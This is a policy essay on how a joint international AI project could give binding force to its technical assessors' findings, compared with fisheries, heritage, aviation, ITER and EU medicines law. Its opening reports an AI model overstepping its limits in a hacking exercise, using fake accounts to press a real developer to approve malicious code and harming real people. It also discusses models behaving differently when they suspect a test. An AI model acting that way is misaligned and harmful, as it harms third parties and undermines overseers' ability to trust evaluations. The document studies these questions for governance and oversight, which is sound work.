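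Whether a model behaved badly can also be disputed. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A defender of the model could point out that it often reasoned that its targets were simulated.

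Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that defence for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in simulation. They found that the model's reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were invalid, and that it often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

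XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the institute and the company disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test was the reason. If a joint project's assessors and engineers disagreed like this about a new system, each government could cite whichever group it preferred.

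The advice from Järviniemi and colleagues already gives half of a rule for handling doubt. The other half would cover good behaviour, which might count only as far as the assessors can show that the model acts the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. This rule is harsh, because a well-aligned model that was very good at spotting tests might never pass, so the governments would also need to specify what evidence could clear it. A sensible starting point would be the estimate cheema asks for of how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour.

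### Perplexity and the choice of measure

A government or a company can also shape a finding by choosing what the technical body measures. One example is the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over using pretraining loss to set limits. Loss is the logarithm of *perplexity*, and a lower figure is better. Constantin reported that OpenAI's leaders call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

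OpenAI measures its models on a private sample of its own code, where lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster. An improvement of 0.1 would have taken four or five years at the old rate and takes about eight months at the new one. If governments had set a limit in these units in 2025, models would have reached it much sooner than the governments planned.

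In reply, Kaplan compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal index of capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The gap opened during reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining when developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan argued that if laboratories capped only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

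OpenAI's history supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems. An inspector who watched only the loss would have missed most of that progress.

Kaplan therefore seems to be right about the measure, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in the answer. A cap on loss would restrict a laboratory that depends on better pretraining more than one that gets its gains from reinforcement learning. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can't compare the scores, and the index in Kaplan's counterexample belongs to Anthropic. These problems exist even if both companies act in good faith. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company's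 position. But OpenAI's leaders didn't say who would check the scores, whereas Kaplan's reply suggests placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

Governments in a joint project would probably divide along similar lines, each preferring the measure on which its own laboratories have the most room left. They could reduce the problem by agreeing on several measures, including some that the technical body takes after all training is complete, and by letting that body hold the test material. Any fixed set of measures will go out of date. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The technical body therefore needs the power to replace a measure, but the change should take effect only from the next scale-up, so that nobody can use it to change the outcome for a system whose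 results are already in. But assessors should be free at any time to report evidence of a danger that the agreed measures miss.

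## Choosing the legal effect of a finding

A carefully worded finding still leaves open what governments have to do about it. At one extreme, ministers receive scientific advice and can agree on something else. At the other, a regulator can forbid a project's next step, and the governments paying for the project have no vote. Civil aviation lies in between, because a state may depart from an international safety standard but must tell everyone that it is doing so.

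| Legal effect | Example | Who can depart, and how | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | European catch limits | Fisheries ministers, by agreeing on a higher limit | Fleets catch more than scientists advised |
| Advice | World Heritage List | A committee of 21 states, usually by consensus | The site joins the list anyway |
| Standard with an opt-out | Civil aviation | Any state, by notifying the others | Other states may restrict its airlines |
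| Binding decision | ITER fusion reactor | None of the partners by a vote | Work waits until the regulator is satisfied |

The duty to give reasons, as in the European medicines rules, is another intermediate form.

### Fishing above the scientific advice

Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises how much fleets can take from each fish stock without damaging future catches. The European Commission draws on this advice to propose catch limits, and the fisheries ministers of the European Union's member states settle the final limits in about three days of closed talks. The limits bind the fleets, but ministers can set them higher than ICES advised simply by agreeing to do so.

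They have done so often. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) collected about 3,000 limits from 2001 to 2015 and matched about half of them to ICES advice. Around seven in ten of the matched limits exceeded the advice. The total excess averaged 20%, counting any limit below the advice as zero excess so that a low limit for one stock did not offset a high limit for another.

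Ministers continued to set about seven in ten limits above the scientists' advice, but the excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015. Anyone who judged the system only by how often ministers followed the advice would have missed this improvement.

The way the EU shares out fish helps explain the pressure. Each country gets a fixed share of each limit, based on its historical catches. A minister who wants more fish for the national fleet therefore has to raise the total or arrange a swap. Carpenter and colleagues found that the countries facing the largest advised cuts tended to end up furthest above the advice, with Spain and Portugal both at 37%. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments in the talks were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country". Because the talks are closed, the figures don't prove who pushed for what.

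A joint AI project with fixed ownership shares would create a similar incentive, because a government that can't increase its share can still make it more valuable by voting to scale up.

In recent years, ministers have followed scientific advice more often where the science is strong. The European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025) reports that ministers set 81% of the 2026 limits for the Atlantic and the waters between Denmark, Norway and Sweden in line with advice on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support indefinitely. These limits are mostly for stocks that the EU manages alone. *Taking stock 2024* (2024), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, found that 94% of the 2024 limits for such stocks followed the advice when scientists had a full assessment, compared with 73% for stocks that the EU shares with Britain.

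When scientists lack the data for a full assessment of a fish stock, they give precautionary advice, which ministers are much readier to exceed. ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2023* (2023) put agreement with the advice at 88% for fully assessed stocks and 41% for the others. Member states may likewise be readier to disregard negative alignment verdicts, which would also rest on a lack of evidence.

The British figures show the same difference, and also how much depends on the definition of an override. In *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, Gilmour and Bell (2026) examined 79 limits for 2026 on behalf of the British government. They judged 31 to be consistent with the advice and 46 inconsistent, and could not score the other two. The pass rate was 47% for limits with full assessments and 15% for those with precautionary advice. The number of passes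 rose from 27 in 2020 to 36 in both 2024 and 2025, then fell to 31 in 2026.

Yet two months earlier the government had told Parliament that it had set limits above the main ICES advice for only 18 stocks, in talks with the EU that covered more than 70 limits. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) reproduces the statement. The two counts cover different sets of negotiations. Gilmour and Bell also apply a stricter test, under which a limit within the advice can still fail because countries' actual catches exceeded the advice in at least two of the previous three years. Both counts are defensible, so a joint AI project should define an override before it starts counting them.

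Some of the departures have a reasonable explanation. The Independent reported that Britain and the EU allowed boats to land 644 tonnes of Celtic Sea cod in 2024, although scientists had advised a catch of zero for six years. Boats catch cod by accident while fishing for other species, so enforcing a limit of zero could close those fisheries too. The two sides have agreed to "look beyond single stock catch advice" and to weigh social and economic effects, according to the Scottish Government's *Mixed fisheries and depleted stocks*. But the campaigner Charles Clover complained that 644 tonnes was equivalent to the entire adult spawning population.

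Stocks have still recovered overall. A Commission paper published by eu.dk reports that 67.5% of stocks in the north-east Atlantic and nearby waters were overfished in 2003 and 21% in 2023. The total weight of fish rose by about 37% between 2003 and 2022. The paper credits catch limits closer to the advice, along with better monitoring and restrictions on fishing effort. A 2013 reform had also committed the EU to fishing its stocks sustainably by 2020, so by then ministers were no longer dealing with advice alone.

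### How the World Heritage Committee came to ignore its advisers

Expert findings are advisory for the World Heritage List, which the United Nations' cultural agency UNESCO runs under a 1972 treaty. Countries nominate sites, and two expert organisations assess them, ICOMOS for cultural sites and IUCN for natural ones. The experts can recommend inscribing a site, referring it back for minor improvements, deferring it for a substantial revision and a new inspection, or rejecting it. A committee of 21 elected states then decides.

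Zunjic (2023), in *Committee Decisions Impact on the World Heritage List*, examined the World Heritage Committee's decisions from 2010 to 2019. When the experts recommended anything other than inscription, the Committee changed the outcome 82.7% of the time on average. Of the 87 sites the experts recommended deferring, the Committee inscribed 47 at once and moved another 21 up to referral. It followed a recommendation to refer only three times in ten years.

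An override rate counts small and large changes equally. *Measuring Divergence* (Patry and Jiang, 2025) therefore measures how far the Committee moved from its experts' advice. It scores inscription as 1, referral as 2, deferral as 3 and rejection as 4. In 2010 the Committee considered 16 nominations that the experts had not recommended for inscription. The experts' scores totalled 45.5 and the Committee's 28, a drop of 17.5. (The half comes from a site on which the two organisations disagreed.) Inscribing every site would have given a total of 16, a drop of 29.5, so the Committee went about 59% of the way from following its experts to inscribing everything. Subtracting this from 100% gives the paper's "concordance factor", which was about 41% that year. The factor averaged around 60% in the mid-2000s and has been around 25% in recent years.

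These numbers leave out the favourable recommendations, which the Committee almost always accepts. The conservation group WWF gave a lower override rate of 46% for natural and mixed sites since 2014, apparently because it counted all nominations. The two rates are fairly consistent, since about half of the recommendations in Zunjic's decade were favourable. Countries also often withdraw a nomination when the experts recommend rejecting it, so some of the experts' successes are missing from the statistics.

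Zunjic read the transcripts of the Committee's debates to see how members justified their decisions. Members concentrated on a site's cultural or natural value and paid less attention to whether anyone was protecting it. One common argument was that inscription would help to protect the site. A government could easily make the same argument about AI, claiming that the project will learn how to control a more capable system by building it.

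Patry and Jiang also cite research describing how career diplomats replaced heritage experts on the Committee, and how members traded support for each other's sites. By 2015 only a minority of members avoided such trading. A state that insists on the experts' advice antagonizes the nominating country, gains nothing, and may need that country's vote later.

The Committee inscribed a site in the United Arab Emirates at its 2025 session even though ICOMOS had recommended rejecting it, and nobody objected, according to *10 Bits Of Trivia About The WHS Of 2025* by Els Slots, who runs a website for heritage enthusiasts. BTA's *Nine New World Heritage Sites Nominated for UNESCO World Heritage List* (2025) reports that the same session approved an Indian site that the experts had wanted to defer. The Committee inscribed another 25 sites in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *25 new properties added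 to UNESCO World Heritage List* (2026), but that total doesn't show how often it overruled its advisers.

The advice seems to have been worth following. Patry and Jiang report that the natural sites the Committee inscribed against IUCN's recommendation tend to have a worse conservation outlook than the rest. This suggests that the experts could tell which sites were weak. It doesn't show that early inscription harmed those sites, since they were probably weaker to begin with.

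The sources don't settle why ministers moved closer to their advisers on fish while the Committee moved away from its own. A plausible reason is that overfishing eventually hurts the same fleets that ministers are trying to please, while a weak heritage site does very little harm to the other members. The EU also had a legal deadline. The Committee's example is worrying for a joint AI project because members gradually stopped paying attention to the experts, even though the formal rules on inscription gave the experts a serious role throughout. Once every member was doing this, no single override stood out.

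### Aviation standards and the right to differ

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, gives its technical work more legal force. Under Article 37 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, states undertake to collaborate in making their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts international standards for this purpose. A standard goes through several stages:

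1. A state, ICAO's secretariat or a panel of specialists proposes it. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of experts whom states nominate and the ICAO Council appoints, reviews the proposal.
2. ICAO sends the draft to every member state for comment, and the Commission revises it.
3. The Council, in which 36 elected states sit, votes on the draft. Article 54 gives the Council the job of adopting standards, and Article 90 requires a two-thirds majority.
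4. ICAO sends the adopted standard to all its members. It takes effect after three months, or a longer period that the Council chooses, unless a majority of member states register their disapproval.
5. A state that can't or won't comply notifies ICAO of the difference under Article 38. If the Council has amended an existing standard, the state has 60 days from the amendment's adoption. ICAO then informs the other members.

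A state that says nothing is treated as accepting the standard, and a state that objects can exempt itself but can't stop the standard from applying to everyone else. In fisheries, by contrast, scientific advice has no effect on fleets until ministers turn it into a limit, so a government that dislikes the advice can press for a different limit before one becomes binding.

Article 38 makes a state's departure from an ICAO standard visible, but does not require the state to prove that its own practice is equally safe. The visibility matters because the duty in Article 33 to recognise other states' certificates for aircraft and crews applies only if the conditions for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a state falls below the minimum, other states have a legal reason to turn its aircraft away.

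There is no reliable figure for the override rate, because many states fail to report their differences. Counting the reported differences would also be a poor measure. The United States files a long list, for example, but many of its differences are minor or reflect stricter rules.

For many years ICAO mostly had to rely on states' own reports of their compliance. Since 1999 its mandatory audit programme has examined whether each state can oversee its aviation industry properly. Auditors check the state's laws, inspector training and airline licensing, and whether it fixes problems. ICAO can declare a *significant safety concern* if a state lets an airline or another licence holder operate without meeting the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. It gives the state a short period to respond and alerts the other members if the problem remains.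 If the state still doesn't fix it, ICAO publishes the concern.

In 2015, ICAO's auditors found that Thailand had licensed airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers that spring, and in June ICAO marked Thailand with a red flag on its public website. In December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services there. The EU reviewed the same problem and decided not to ban Thai airlines. Thailand created a new aviation authority and rechecked its international airlines. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

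ICAO published a finding but grounded no aircraft, and other governments decided separately how much business to deny Thailand. In the payoff model, this lost business is a penalty for overriding, and it seems to have been large enough in this case. Thailand depends heavily on tourism, and its airlines need foreign airports. The penalty would be less effective against a country whose market everyone else needs, and in a joint AI project the state most tempted to depart may well be in that position.

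The Chicago Convention also makes an exception to the right to differ. Over the high seas, Article 12 requires every aircraft to follow ICAO's rules of the air, and a state can't substitute its own. This is because two aircraft approaching each other over the Atlantic need the same rules about who gives way, and neither government controls the airspace. So even a system built on national opt-outs doesn't allow them where one state's different rules would directly endanger others.

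### The regulator that held up ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it together, and their representatives sit on a council that controls the budget and schedule but not nuclear safety. Article 14 of their 2006 treaty requires the ITER Organization to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. International organisations usually have extensive immunity from their host country's laws, so this was a significant concession by the other partners.

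France authorised the reactor in 2012, and its nuclear regulator set *hold points*, stages that the project couldn't pass without permission. One concerned the assembly of the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that will contain the fusion fuel. Its steel vacuum vessel consists of nine huge sectors, and mistakes are extremely difficult to correct once workers have welded the sectors together.

In January 2022 the regulator wrote to the ITER Organization that it couldn't release this hold point. The regulator was not satisfied with the estimates of radiation levels around the machine or with the plans for shielding people. More shielding would add weight, and it wanted better evidence that the building could carry the load. The first sectors had also arrived with edges that didn't match the design, which raised doubts about the welds.

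The partners could not override this decision by a vote. They could have tried to amend their treaty or persuade France to change its law, but the ITER Organization went back to work on the safety case instead. It also continued with steps it could undo. In May 2022 it lowered the first sector into the assembly pit without welding it to another. It then found that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the machine's thermal shields, and in 2023 it lifted the sector out for repairs.

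A new schedule in 2024 set the start of research operations for 2034, whereas the old plan had first plasma in 2025. It also moved the first use of the full fusion fuel, deuterium and tritium, from 2035 to 2039. The ITER Organization estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion. It also planned to make its safety case in stages, starting with experiments that produce less radiation. By mid-2025 it had put two repaired sectors into the pit.

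The regulator's hold was not the only cause of the delay. The misshapen edges and cracked pipes needed repair in any case, the pandemic had slowed deliveries, and the 2025 date was already unrealistic. The hold may also have saved money by keeping workers from welding sectors they would later have had to take apart. ITER's partners do not seem to have overridden the regulator, but one major confrontation is too little evidence to estimate how reliable the arrangement is.

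AI projects could also use a staged safety case. A project that can't show that a system is safe to deploy might first ask for permission to train it and study it in isolation. This is sensible if the early stages are less dangerous. But it can also lead to stage-by-stage approval of a project that nobody would have approved as a whole, especially if each stage adds to the money already spent.

ITER's arrangement depends on France in ways the other partners can't fully control. On 1 January 2025 France merged the regulator with the institute that had provided its technical assessments, and the other partners had no vote on the merger. Critics had worried that it would weaken the separation between experts and decision-makers, which is the Red Book's old concern.

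### What AI would be missing

Advice works tolerably well for fisheries because mistakes are usually visible and often reversible. Scientists assess the stock again, and ministers who allowed too much fishing can cut the limit. Governments that lost control of an AI system might not get a chance to correct their mistake. If they followed nine out of ten negative alignment verdicts, they would have a better record than the EU's ministers have on fish, but the tenth system could still cause a catastrophe. Purely advisory findings therefore seem too weak for scale-ups.

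An opt-out on the aviation model needs standards that specialists broadly accept, inspectors who can detect when a state departs from them, and other states that can withhold something valuable in response. Aviation standards draw on decades of accident investigations, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about how to test whether a system is aligned. Detection is also harder for AI. An airline has to land its aircraft in other countries to do business there, but a state could train a system in a closed facility and tell nobody until it had finished.

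The most important difference is how well other states can protect themselves by responding. A government that bars an unsafe airline both punishes the other state and keeps the dangerous aircraft out of its own airspace. If a member of the joint project scaled up despite a negative verdict, the others could withhold money, chips or access to their markets. The threat of this might deter it, but the penalties wouldn't protect them from a system that escaped and spread through computer networks. The hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations outside the test is a small example of how an AI system's actions can reach people who never agreed to the risk.

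A scale-up is therefore more like a flight over the high seas than a domestic airline licence. There is a good case for letting states differ on matters whose effects stay mostly at home, such as how they license ordinary uses of the project's models, but a much weaker one when one member's decision exposes all the others to the same catastrophe.

That points towards a binding regulator, and a joint AI project would share some of the conditions that made one possible at ITER. A large training run needs an identifiable data centre with a lot of power, and the start of the run is a natural hold point. But a state with a copy of the project's model could continue training it in another data centre, whereas ITER's partners couldn't quietly copy a half-built reactor and finish it elsewhere. The regulator would therefore also need some control over the copies and the chips. It could do nothing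 about a rival outside the project, and fear of such a rival would give the project's members a stronger reason to defy the regulator than ITER's partners have had.

The host country's incentives would also be different. France has much to gain from ITER, but an accident would threaten people living nearby first, so the French regulator protects its own public by being strict. With AI, the harm could fall on every country while the host collected an unusually large share of the benefits. If the host were the United States, the leading member under Forethought's proposal, its regulator would be judging a project that its own government led and perhaps wanted to speed up, which is uncomfortably close to the position of the British experts on BSE.

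The members could instead give the power to a joint regulator, or put the data centres in a country with a smaller stake. Either would reduce the conflict of interest, but a joint regulator would depend on the host to enforce its decisions, and the leading state might refuse to keep its most valuable technology abroad.

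## Requiring reasons for an override and letting a court test them

If the leading state in a joint AI project won't accept a binding regulator, the members could still require any majority of governments that overrides a negative alignment verdict to justify its decision in court. The European Union's medicines law works roughly this way. The European Commission makes the final decision on a new drug, but it must explain in writing any departure from the experts' opinion, and the manufacturer can sue.

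### From application to decision

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU goes through these stages:

1. It applies to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, whose members national governments nominate, assesses the drug's quality, safety and efficacy and adopts an opinion.
2. If the opinion is unfavourable, the company has 15 days to say that it wants a re-examination and 60 days to send detailed grounds, under rules quoted in a judgment on BAILII, a free legal database. The committee then adopts a final opinion.
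3. The agency sends the final opinion, with the committee's reasons, to the Commission, the member states and the company.
4. The Commission drafts a decision. If the draft departs from the opinion, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation of the differences.
5. A Standing Committee of member states' representatives votes on the draft. If a qualified majority (55% of the states, with 65% of the population) votes against it, the Commission can't adopt it. It can amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee, where the states vote again.
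6. The company can challenge the final decision in the EU's General Court, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

The Commission almost always follows the opinion. Open departures are so rare that lawyers still discuss one from 2012, over a drug called Orphacol. The duty to give reasons probably helps, but so does the fact that a single drug seldom matters much to any government and the Commission has no drug of its own to sell. A state that believes it is losing a race to build the most capable AI would have far more to gain from an override, so the low rate of overrides in medicines is weak evidence that the same rules would restrain such a state.

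### What counts as a sufficient reason

The main test for such reasons comes from a dispute about animal feed. Farmers used the antibiotic virginiamycin to make animals grow faster, and Denmark feared that this would breed bacteria resistant to a related drug used in people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded in 1998 that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council's ministers banned it anyway that December, and Pfizer sued. Pfizer was the only producer in the world, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case.

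The Court of First Instance ruled for the ministers in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), but it limited when an institution may disregard a scientific opinion. Under paragraph 199, the institution must give specific reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council met this standard because it had drawn on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports from other expert bodies. It had used much of the same evidence as the committee to reach a different conclusion.

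The ministers in this case wanted more caution than their advisers did, but the test applies equally to governments that want less.

The Court of First Instance also decided *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) the same day, a similar case about another feed antibiotic, bacitracin zinc. It held that institutions facing complex scientific questions may withdraw an additive without consulting the relevant scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances, and only with other guarantees of objectivity. It also held that the advice must rest on excellence, independence and transparency, principles the Commission had adopted after BSE. A government therefore can't easily avoid the duty to answer a scientific opinion by preventing one from being written.

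This protection has a large gap. The judges in *Alpharma* gave the political institutions broad discretion to decide how much risk society should accept. Suppose a technical body estimates a 0.5% to 6% chance of losing control of an AI system. A government that argued the true figure is below 1% would need scientific reasons as good as the technical body's. But it could instead accept the estimate and argue that even a 6% risk is worth taking to stay ahead of a rival. Scientific evidence can't refute that argument, and a court applying *Alpharma* would have few grounds to reject it.

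Writing an acceptance threshold into the project's founding treaty would mostly solve this problem. A court can't easily judge whether 6% is too much, but it can check whether 6% exceeds the 1% the governments agreed to. The governments would have to amend the treaty to avoid that limit.

*Alpharma* poses another difficulty for a negative alignment verdict. The judges ruled that institutions may act before a danger is fully proven, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. A laboratory could argue that the risk from a system not yet trained is purely hypothetical, since nobody has observed it misbehaving. Medicines law largely avoids this argument by requiring authorisation in advance. The company has to show that its drug is acceptably safe, and the agency can refuse without showing that the drug harms people. Judging AI systems by the upper bound of their estimated risk would put the same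 burden of proof on a joint project's engineers.

A government might also accept the finding and claim to have dealt with the danger. In 2021 the Commission renewed its approval of the insecticide cypermethrin. According to ClientEarth, the European Food Safety Authority had identified high risks to aquatic life, to honeybees and to other insects and similar creatures outside the treated fields. The Commission attached conditions that were supposed to reduce the exposure. PAN Europe, a network of anti-pesticide groups, challenged the renewal.

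The General Court sided with the Commission in 2024. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges let the Commission renew an approval despite such concerns if its conditions reduced the risk "actually and not theoretically". The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in December 2025. PAN Europe explains in its letter to the Commission, *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), that the lower court had failed to check whether the measures were realistic and that the food safety authority had never validated them. PAN Europe won the case and has an interest in reading the judgment broadly, but its basic point seems sound.

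Governments in a joint AI project could easily do something similar, for example by approving a scale-up on condition that the engineers isolate the system and monitor it constantly. If the technical body assessed those measures and still returned a negative verdict, the approval is an override. If it hasn't assessed them, nobody knows whether they would work, and the governments should have to submit them for assessment before approving the scale-up.

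### How closely judges look at the science

A court can require scientific reasons without being able to tell whether they are right, and EU judges usually avoid deciding that question. When the drug company Vanda challenged the Commission's refusal to authorise its schizophrenia medicine Fanaptum, the General Court rejected all five of its arguments in December 2019. *General Court Backs European Commission in Refusal to Approve Schizophrenia Medicine* (2019), a memo by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, explains that those arguments were mostly based on a different reading of the evidence, which the judges declined to substitute for the experts' reading.

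The court's review was limited. It checked the Commission's decision only for a manifest error of assessment or a misuse of powers. It checked whether the scientific committee had functioned properly, and whether the committee's opinion was internally consistent and gave adequate reasons. Vanda couldn't challenge the opinion separately, but the court considered it because it formed part of the Commission's reasoning.

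Vanda had also argued that the committee overlooked how badly patients needed new treatments. The court agreed that the need existed but held that this couldn't make the authorities "less demanding" about safety. The committee's concerns included heart problems and sudden unexplained deaths in the trials. An AI laboratory might make a similar argument about the need to keep up with a rival, and this part of the judgment would be a useful precedent against it. Years later Vanda applied again for the same substance, and the European Medicines Agency's *Iloperidone Vanda Pharmaceuticals* (2026) records another negative opinion in February 2026. The company gave notice that it would ask for a re-examination, then withdrew it.

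This restraint protected a cautious finding in Vanda's case because the Commission had followed its experts. If the Commission had overridden them, the same restraint might have protected the override. The *Pfizer* test is meant to prevent this, but judges still have to decide whether a government's reasons are as good as the technical body's. A well-funded government could produce a long but flawed report by credentialed scientists, and a generalist court might struggle to see the flaws.

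Krajewski (2023), in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, argues that formulas such as "manifest error" matter less than the institutional setting in which judges handle uncertain facts. The article compares the EU's courts with a board of appeal. The European Chemicals Agency's board of appeal includes a technically qualified member as well as lawyers. A joint AI project would probably need a similar board, but it would be hard to find a member who understands frontier systems and has no ties to the laboratories that build them.

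### Orphacol

In the Orphacol case, the Commission did override its experts. Orphacol contains cholic acid and treats two rare liver disorders that can kill infants within weeks or months without proper treatment. French hospitals had used cholic acid since 1993. By October 2009, when the French company Laboratoires CTRS applied for EU-wide authorisation, doctors had diagnosed only 90 patients with the disorders, 19 of whom received treatment in France.

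The company had not run the usual trials. It relied on a rule that lets an applicant submit published literature instead of trial results if a substance has been in well-established medical use in the EU for at least ten years. The agency's committee recommended authorisation on 16 December 2010. The Commission asked for clarifications, and the committee adopted a revised, also positive, opinion on 14 April 2011.

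In July the Commission drafted a refusal anyway. The member states' Standing Committee voted against the draft on 13 October, and the appeal committee did the same on 8 November. These votes blocked the override but didn't authorise the drug. In December the responsible commissioner told the company that the Commission couldn't grant an authorisation because the legal conditions weren't met, and couldn't formally refuse one because of the vote. Without a decision, the company still couldn't market the drug across the EU.

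CTRS sued in January 2012. According to the General Court's *Laboratoires CTRS v European Commission* (2012), the Commission then put a new draft refusal to the Standing Committee, which delivered no opinion on 8 May. On 22 May the court told the parties it would give judgment on 7 June, and on 25 May the Commission adopted the refusal. The new decision replaced the one CTRS was challenging, so the court held that it no longer needed to rule on that challenge. It ordered the Commission to pay the company's costs, citing the exceptional circumstances and the three-day gap between the notice and the refusal.

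The company started again in July 2012 and won a year later. The outcome, as the General Court (2013) described it in a press release, rested mainly on how the judges interpreted the law:

| Issue | Commission's position | Outcome in court | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can use in hospital preparations count as well-established use? | No | Yes, and CTRS had proved it | Law, applied to the record |
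| Can an applicant relying on such use also plead exceptional circumstances for missing data? | No | Yes | Law |
| Would approval undermine the rules on children's medicines and innovation? | Yes | No | Mostly law |
| Would a controlled trial be ethical? | Did not dispute the committee's view that it would not | The court relied on the committee | Science and medical ethics |

The Commission had disagreed with its experts on legal grounds, so the court could overrule it without making its own assessment of whether cholic acid was safe and effective. The judges accepted the committee's view that a controlled trial would expose patients to liver damage or death, and pointed out that the Commission hadn't challenged it. The case is therefore of little help in predicting how the *Pfizer* test works when a government produces rival science.

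CTRS had also complained that the Commission broke the rules on committee votes. *General Court annuls decision of the Commission to refuse marketing authorisation* (2013), published by Brick Court Chambers, the chambers of the company's barrister, notes that the court found it unnecessary to rule on this, so it remained unsettled whether the Commission was entitled to try a second time after losing two votes.

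The Commission authorised Orphacol on 12 September 2013, ten weeks after the judgment, according to the General Court's *Laboratoires CTRS v European Commission* (2015). Almost 33 months had passed since the first positive opinion.

A joint AI project could copy the protections and fix some of the weaknesses. Governments could turn an argument about safety into one about law, for example by claiming that a training run isn't a scale-up under the treaty. A court could settle such disputes, which is a good reason to have one. The treaty should also let a lawsuit continue when the governing body replaces the challenged decision with another that has the same effect. But the kind of deadlock that harmed Orphacol's patients would be useful here if the default rule is to stop.

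### Asking the experts again

The Commission can also send a question back to the committee, which is milder than openly overriding it. Sometimes this only fills a gap. In September 2013, at the manufacturer's request, the Commission asked the committee to add to its report on the multiple sclerosis drug Tecfidera an assessment of whether the ingredient was a new active substance. The judgment on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site, records that the committee issued a revised opinion two months later. The question mattered commercially because a new active substance gets years of protection from generic competitors. But the committee hadn't yet answered it, so the Commission wasn't asking it to change a finding.

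Translarna was a harder case. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease of childhood, and had been on the market under a conditional authorisation since 2014. In September 2023 the committee recommended against renewing the authorisation because further studies had not confirmed that the drug worked. It repeated that recommendation in January 2024 after a re-examination. Patients' families objected strongly, and in May the Commission returned the opinion and asked the committee to reconsider the evidence, including data from patient registries. The committee again recommended against renewal in June and confirmed its recommendation in October.

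The Commission refused the renewal in March 2025, 18 months after the first negative opinion. The committee's finding stood, but the drug remained on sale in the meantime. According to the manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, the Commission also pointed out legal provisions under which individual member states could let patients keep using the drug.

The Commission's questions about lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, pointed towards more caution. The committee first recommended refusal in July 2024, then recommended approval for a narrower group of patients that November, after the company asked for a re-examination. In January 2025 the Commission asked the committee to consider newer safety information and whether the instructions for reducing risk were clear enough. The committee saw no reason to change its opinion. The member states then failed to reach a qualified majority for or against in either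 the Standing Committee or the appeal committee, and the Commission authorised the drug in April.

The committee held to its conclusion both times, which is encouraging, but two public cases can't show how often experts soften an opinion because they expect a second request. Sending a question back can be sensible when new evidence has appeared. But *Orphacol* (García Molyneux, 2013), a case note on the later judgment, cites a ruling on genetically modified crops in which the General Court held that the Commission may not keep asking the food safety authority for opinions "in a dilatory manner" while it waits for new data.

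The effect of returning a finding to the experts depends on what happens while they reconsider it. Patients could keep taking Translarna in the meantime, so delay favoured those who disliked the finding. If an AI system had not yet been trained and the default was to stop, delay would keep it untrained, and a government in a hurry would have little reason to ask for a return. The danger is greater for a system already in use, because it could keep running during the delay. A project might therefore allow one return per finding, require the governing body to say what new evidence justifies it, and suspend the system until the experts respond.

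### Attacking the experts' impartiality

Judges rarely second-guess the science, so a company challenging a finding often does better to question the impartiality of the people who made it. D&A Pharma did this after the Commission refused to authorise Hopveus, its treatment for alcohol dependence, in July 2020. One expert the agency consulted during the re-examination had ties to a competing product. The General Court dismissed the case, but the Court of Justice annulled the refusal in 2024, according to its press release.

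Baker McKenzie's *EU Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check* (2024) explains that, under the court's reasoning, overlapping roles alone can create a conflict of interest, however well the expert behaves. The judges also rejected the idea that making the decision as a group solves this problem. One adviser's conflict was enough to invalidate the refusal, even though other people wrote the opinion.

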